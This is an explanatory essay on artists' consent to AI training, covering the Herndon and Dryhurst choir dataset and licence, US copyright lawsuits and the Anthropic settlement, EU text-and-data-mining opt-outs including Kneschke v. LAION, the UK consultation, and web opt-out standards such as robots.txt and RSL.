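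Ding, Jäger and colleagues (2024), in *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice*, reported the results of a survey:

- 4% of respondents were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst training a model for the exhibition.
- Over 25% were uncomfortable with other people training models on the recordings.
- 92% wanted credit for their choir, and 34% wanted credit as individuals.

The paper reports "over 100 responses from each of the 15 choirs". Elsewhere it puts the number of singers in the hundreds, so the total across all choirs was probably a little over 100.

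Ding and colleagues conclude that openness about the process can reduce distrust. The gap between 4% and 25% is consistent with that, but it could also have a simpler explanation: the singers had met Herndon and Dryhurst and had not met the others. Either way, the gap is good evidence that a single yes or no to AI training doesn't capture what people care about, because most of these singers had already agreed to one model and a substantial minority were reluctant about the next.

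The team then ran an online poll on licence terms, in which participants agreed or disagreed with short statements. Only 37 people took part, casting about 700 votes. Around 80% supported non-commercial sharing if users credited the choirs and passed on the same terms. Two of the three opinion groups were wary of public sharing and for-profit uses.

Serpentine (2025) published a licence in January that largely follows those preferences. People may train models on the recordings for their own non-commercial art, research or private use. They may not pass the recordings on or extract the soloists, and if they publish a model, they must let others reuse it on similar non-commercial terms. Serpentine's intermediary can grant or refuse commercial requests and attach conditions, which could in principle include payment. A user who breaks the rules loses the licence and must delete the data. The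 licence is backed by an agreement that pools the singers' rights as performers and a mandate for the intermediary to exercise the soloists' data protection rights.

The singers therefore influenced the terms, but the licence does not give them a vote on each new request. The licence also relies heavily on existing law. Performers' rights and data protection gave the intermediary something to license and a way to enforce it, which Spawning's registry lacked.

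### "They like being asked"

Herndon later gave a simpler account of the experiment, telling Adobe Design that the singers had no wish to go into the fine detail of how others might use their data, "but they like being asked". The turnout supports her first point, since only 37 people out of hundreds answered. But those who did clearly distinguished between uses, and commercial use mattered to them a good deal. It might be fairer to conclude that singers will answer a few broad questions about who may use their voices and for what, and would rather leave the rest to someone they trust.

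She also said that "we ended up putting most recordings into the public domain", but that does not match the published terms for the UK recordings. The dataset card requires commercial users to negotiate a separate licence and lists only a compressed preview as available. In June 2025, SXSW London's *Holly Herndon Ai Choral Dataset Recording* invited more people to sing for the UK dataset, and the singers had to sign an agreement meant to ensure that they kept their rights. Herndon may have been thinking of later recordings, or using "public domain" loosely for recordings that the public can obtain. Serpentine could also have changed the terms, but no such change is known. Releasing the UK recordings without restrictions would have gone against the preferences of most of the people who voted.

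Starmirror, which continued the project on more open terms, ran at the KW Institute for Contemporary Art in Berlin until January 2026 and at K21 in Düsseldorf from June to October. Visitors sang with local choirs from a songbook based on *Ordo Virtutum*, a twelfth-century morality play by Hildegard von Bingen. According to Hube, the Berlin recordings went into a public choral dataset, and the AI choir trained on them debuted in Düsseldorf. An accompanying app let people add pictures to Public Diffusion's training data. Contributors to both collections knew in advance that they were making training data, which people who posted pictures online before image generators existed could not have known.

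### Herndon's position since late 2025

In the Adobe interview, Herndon calls intellectual property an "important yet outdated structure that doesn't work for the AI era". She accepts that it protects artists in some cases, but says that in others it protects the largest companies and keeps smaller organisations from experimenting. She describes the public domain as "the cleanest option we came up with".

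Her worry about small organisations is reasonable. If training requires licences, a company with money or a large catalogue can continue, while an artist building a model at home may have to stop. Public-domain data removes the cost of licences, but it does so for large companies too. Google and Amazon can train on PD12M as freely as any artist, and can add any other data they can buy. Both companies also helped Spawning make PD12M, Google with computing credits and Amazon with free hosting.

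Herndon also concedes that technical solutions such as Have I Been Trained need "either government enforcement or widespread adoption", a point she made less firmly to Klein in 2024. The couple's emphasis has changed more. In 2022 they were building ways for artists to opt out of AI training, but in November 2025 they told Berlin Art Link (*Holly Herndon & Mat Dryhurst*, 2025) that questions about authorship and IP were "less interesting than the idea of contributing to culture".

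Dryhurst seems to have moved in a similar direction, though the evidence is thin. In The Culture Journalist's *Opinionated software*, the description of his return to the podcast says he discussed what running Spawning taught him about the limits of copyright debates, but doesn't specify which limits. It also says he considers open models critical to creative control while a few companies dominate AI.

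A public-domain release respects consent in that the contributor chooses it, but the choice is permanent. A singer who gives up all rights in a recording in 2025 cannot object when a company sells a synthetic choir trained on it in 2030, and has no claim to a share of the sales. Dryhurst's objection to old recording contracts applies too, although a well-informed volunteer is in a better position than a musician who needed a record deal.

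An amateur singer may lose little by giving recordings away, since few choirs earn much from them. It is also much cheaper than running the UK data trust, which took two law firms and a dedicated steward for 483 singers. A singer who mainly wants to contribute to something larger may be happy with that. The illustrator, however, makes her living from her drawings. If she puts them in the public domain, she has no exclusive right left to sell, and anyone can offer the same style plug-in for less.

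## How lawsuits, laws and web standards have fared, 2023 to 2026

Herndon expected shared standards to come first and a market in permissions to follow. She now accepts that technical tools need government enforcement or widespread adoption. Some artists sued for copyright infringement without waiting for either, the kind of fight she and Dryhurst had hoped to avoid. European lawmakers had already made the opt-out a legal rule.

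### Andersen v. Stability AI

Three visual artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in a California federal court in January 2023, seeking to represent every artist in the same position. Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI* lists their original claims. The main one was that the companies had infringed copyright by using billions of scraped images without permission and by generating pictures in the artists' styles. Others concerned the right of publicity, unfair competition and DeviantArt's privacy policies.

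Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the complaint that October. McKernan and Ortiz lost their copyright claims because they had not registered their works with the US Copyright Office, which the owner of an American work must do before suing. Many working artists never register anything, since registering each work or batch takes time and money. The plaintiffs rewrote their complaint, adding more artists and a fourth defendant, the AI company Runway.

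In August 2024 Orrick let the central copyright claims proceed. According to JIPEL, a law journal at New York University, he found two theories plausible. One is that the image model is an infringing copy because it holds the artists' works in a transformed state. The other is that a company distributes those works whenever it distributes the model. Both depend on whether the model contains the protected pictures in some form, a question Orrick left for later.

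Herndon claims that a trained model contains no snippets of the originals. If the artists can show that Stable Diffusion retains versions of their pictures, her claim would be wrong for at least some image models, and copyright could apply to the finished model as well as to the copies made to train it.

Judge Orrick will hear arguments on 29 September 2027 about whether the case can go ahead as a class action and whether either side should win without a trial, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). He has not set a trial date. The copyright claims against all four companies are still pending, as are trademark-law claims against Midjourney. Almost four years after filing, the case has produced no ruling on fair use and no money for artists.

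### Two judges on fair use

Authors got rulings sooner, in June 2025, when two federal judges in San Francisco decided two days apart whether companies could train language models on books without permission. Both sided with the companies on training itself but disagreed about what could make training unlawful.

In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training the Claude models on books was fair use because its purpose was so different from that of the books. He also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, scan them and keep the scans. But he did not excuse the company for downloading millions of books from pirate sites. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* explains that he sent this part to trial because Anthropic had allegedly kept the files as a permanent library even after deciding not to train on some of them.

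In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the company, but mainly because the thirteen authors had offered too little evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. He thought training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, and that authors with better evidence could often win.

The judges differed over what counts as harm. Suppose a model trained on a novelist's romances produces thousands of new ones that copy none of her sentences, and some of her readers buy those instead. Alsup would not count her lost sales as harm, because copyright does not protect an author from competition by books that don't infringe. Chhabria would, because a model can produce competing books at a speed and scale that no human writer could match.

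Chhabria's reasoning is close to Herndon's point about scale, a problem she sought to remedy outside copyright. If other judges follow him, copyright may provide part of a remedy. Herndon's case for a new rule becomes stronger if they follow Alsup, because a developer could then buy one second-hand copy of each book and train on it without asking anyone.

No appeals court has reviewed either decision on training. The parties in Bartz settled, and *AI Copyright Litigation Update* (Contreras, 2026) records no early appeal in Kadrey as of July. The Kadrey plaintiffs still have a claim that Meta distributed books to other users while downloading them by torrent, where users pass pieces of a file to one another. The hearing on that claim is set for 25 February 2027 (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order*, 2026).

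An appeals court did rule against an AI developer in September 2026, on rather different facts. The startup ROSS Intelligence had built a search engine for legal research. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos using thousands of headnotes (short summaries of points of law) from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the court that this was not fair use. ROSS had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and wanted to replace Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

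The decision settles little for artists. ROSS's program returned passages from existing court opinions and generated nothing new. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the judges emphasized this difference. Copyright lawyers nonetheless expect people to test the reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately. The case also gives some support to Herndon's worry about who benefits from strict control, since the winner was a large publisher and the loser a small company that has since closed. But ROSS, unlike an artist experimenting at home, advertised itself as a substitute for the product it had copied from.

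### What the Anthropic settlement paid for

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated books and potentially enormous damages. The company agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports a payment of about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. Authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them.

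Anthropic's settlement is far larger than anything a registry or voluntary scheme has paid artists. But it compensates people for piracy, and Alsup had already ruled that the training was lawful. Anthropic did not have to retrain its models, and a competitor that buys its books would owe nothing under the same reasoning. The settlement therefore gives developers a reason to be careful about where they get their copies, but not to ask for consent.

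The Anthropic settlement also left out many of the people whose work the company took. Only books registered with the Copyright Office in time qualified, so a novelist who had registered one of her two pirated books would be paid only for that one. For most trade books, the default split the money equally between author and publisher, which would leave her about $1,500 before legal costs. That is a better outcome for authors than Cory Doctorow's prediction that publishers would capture the value of a right over training, but it shows why ownership contracts matter.

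Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports that two law firms have appealed their exclusion from the lawyers' fees. Their appeal does not concern fair use. Music publishers are still suing Anthropic in a separate case over song lyrics. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that the judge in that case called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" at a hearing in October 2026.

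Lawsuits have also pushed some companies towards licences. Warner Music settled with the AI music companies Suno and Udio and planned joint music platforms with both, according to PYMNTS. When Warner announced the Suno deal in November 2025, it said artists could decide whether their voices and likenesses appeared in new AI-generated music. Warner's lawsuits thus led to something very close to the opt-in that Herndon wants for voices, though it covers artists on Warner's terms.

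### The opt-out in EU law

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, and courts in the EU have so far treated AI training as a form of it. Article 3 lets research organisations copy works for scientific research, and owners cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access and mine them for any purpose, unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. Under Article 4(3), reservations for works published online should be machine-readable.

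For a commercial developer, the steps are roughly these:

1. Downloading a picture for training makes a copy, which normally requires the owner's permission.
2. If the owner has said nothing, Article 4 supplies the permission.
3. If the owner has made a valid reservation, Article 4 no longer applies and the developer needs a licence.

The opt-out binds developers only because copyright gives the owner a right over copying. Without that right, a developer could ignore a reservation as easily as an entry in Spawning's registry. This makes it harder to contrast consent tools with copyright. The EU rules are a precedent for Spawning's approach, as Herndon told Klein, but they depend on the legal structure she has called outdated.

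Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has also required providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including a way to identify and respect reservations of rights. Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION* gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Regulators can act without an artist bringing a lawsuit, but the artist does not receive the fine.

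### Kneschke v. LAION

The first serious test of the opt-out involved the dataset that Spawning's registry was built around. Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued LAION over a picture it had downloaded in 2021 from a stock photo site. LAION used an existing model to check whether the picture matched its caption, then listed the picture's web address in its dataset. It did not train a model on the picture. The site's terms of use prohibited automated copying, but they were written in ordinary English.

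A regional court in Hamburg ruled for LAION in 2024 because it found that LAION was doing scientific research. The judges suggested that the general exception for text and data mining would not have protected LAION, because an opt-out written in plain language might well count as machine-readable now that language models can interpret ordinary text.

The city's higher court upheld the result in December 2025 but rejected that suggestion. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* explains that, under the court's test, software must be able to interpret the reservation well enough to skip the work automatically, not just read the words. The judges concluded that the site's terms failed this test given the technology of 2021, so the general exception also covered LAION.

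That leaves the current law unclear. A language model in 2026 can easily interpret a sentence banning "automated programs", so the same terms might be valid for a download made today. Other European courts have not agreed on a test. In cases that were not about AI training, a court in Amsterdam required reservations that automated systems could detect and process in practice, while a Danish court accepted a ban on scraping in a publicly accessible web policy.

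The research exception limits artists' power to opt out, because owners cannot reserve their works from scientific research. Even a perfect machine-readable opt-out would not have won Kneschke his case, and a nonprofit can compile a list such as LAION-5B despite every objection. A commercial developer who downloads the pictures later makes its own copies and has to rely on Article 4, so an opt-out can still have an effect at that stage. Spawning's registry is well placed for this because software checks it just before a download.

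Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the judgment date.

### The UK's change of mind

In December 2024 the UK government proposed following the EU by letting developers train on any work they could lawfully access unless the owner had opted out. It called this its preferred option. More than 11,500 people and organisations responded. Among those who used the online form, 88% wanted developers to get a licence in every case, and 3% supported the government's plan. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

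The consultation was not a representative poll, because the people with most to lose had the most reason to respond. Respondents objected in principle, but they also doubted that artists could make an opt-out work with the tools available, and the government could not point to a standard to prove them wrong. In the UK, the lack of good tools helped defeat legislation that would have relied on them. Spawning's founders had hoped that such tools would make legislation less necessary.

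British artists have kept strong rights in law, since the UK has no general copyright exception for commercial text and data mining, but those rights do not cover training done abroad. In 2025 the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim in London that Stability AI had infringed copyright by training Stable Diffusion, because it could not show that the training took place in the UK.

### Who uses the standards, and who obeys them

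An opt-out protects an artist only if the artist knows about it and can set it, and the developer's crawler reads and obeys it. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined each of these conditions for robots.txt in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*. They surveyed 203 professional artists, checked the websites of more than 1,100 artists, and set up their own sites to see which AI crawlers would ignore the file.

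Nearly all the artists surveyed (96%) wanted a tool to deter AI crawlers, but about 60% were not familiar with robots.txt. More than three quarters of the artist websites studied ran on hosting platforms that did not let the artist edit the file. Squarespace, a website builder, offers a simple switch that blocks AI crawlers, but only 17% of the artists there had turned it on. This is good evidence for Newton-Rex's objection that silence does not amount to consent.

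Compliance was better than many artists would expect. Most crawlers that large companies used to gather training data obeyed the file, with the clear exception of Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance. Many crawlers that fetch pages for AI assistants did not. This kind of test can only detect crawlers that identify themselves, so it probably overstates compliance across the web.

Few websites have adopted Spawning's ai.txt file. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, found it on 4 of 502 publishers' sites. News publishers were not Spawning's main audience, but they have technical staff and a strong interest in controlling AI training. If even they did not adopt the file, few AI developers had a reason to look for it.

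The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's basic standards, set up a working group to agree on a common vocabulary for AI preferences and a way to put them in robots.txt. By December 2025 the work had largely stalled, according to a Wolters Kluwer article by one of the editors of the group's draft. The draft defined two terms, "Foundation Model Production" and "Search", and members were not close to agreeing on either.

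The vocabulary matters because a crawler can't obey a preference it can't classify. Suppose the illustrator writes "no AI" on her site. She may want to keep her drawings out of image generators but still appear in a search engine that uses AI to rank results. A developer could remove her from search by reading the phrase too broadly, or train on her work by reading it too narrowly.

Companies have moved faster. In September 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of websites, introduced three categories of use: AI training, AI input and search. In December a group of mainly American publishers and delivery networks released version 1.0 of Really Simple Licensing (RSL). With RSL, a site's robots.txt directs crawlers to a licence file, where the owner can forbid a use, allow it or name a price. The illustrator could allow search and charge for training. This comes closer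 than a plain opt-out to the inclusion and payment Klein asked Herndon for.

RSL still depends on developers who are willing to pay, or on a delivery network that blocks those who aren't. Wolters Kluwer warns that without open standards, such systems could create new intermediaries who charge for access to the web. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that defends fair use, opposes rightsholders using technical standards to control uses that copyright law permits. A standard can give artists the say Herndon wants for them where the law gives them none, but it could also restrict researchers and archivists who never needed permission.

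### Which should lead?

To link the legal rule to a technical one, the European Commission plans to publish a list of generally agreed opt-out methods and review it at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI would have to respect the listed methods. The Commission also sought a study on whether a central opt-out registry is feasible. An official registry could have the legal force that Spawning's lacked, but a list of web addresses would still miss copies at unregistered addresses.

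Lawsuits have arguably done more for artists than standards have. They produced $1.5 billion and helped get record companies and AI developers to negotiate. Stability's promise to honour opt-outs, by comparison, covered at most a few percent of its training images.

There is also a reasonable case for web standards. Stability promised to honor opt-outs a month before Andersen sued, so at least one developer acted without a court order. An illustrator with unregistered drawings had no share in the Anthropic settlement and may never be able to afford a lawyer, but she can change a setting on her website in a minute. Standards also let her state a preference before training starts, whereas a court usually awards money afterwards.

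Evidence from the EU suggests that copyright law and technical standards need each other, though this is an inference and not something the courts have held. EU copyright law gives a refusal legal force, and a technical standard is supposed to make the refusal usable. The law came first, which is the reverse of the order Herndon proposed. Legislators created the right to opt out in 2019, and more than six years later the engineers working on a common standard had not agreed on the meaning of two of its terms.
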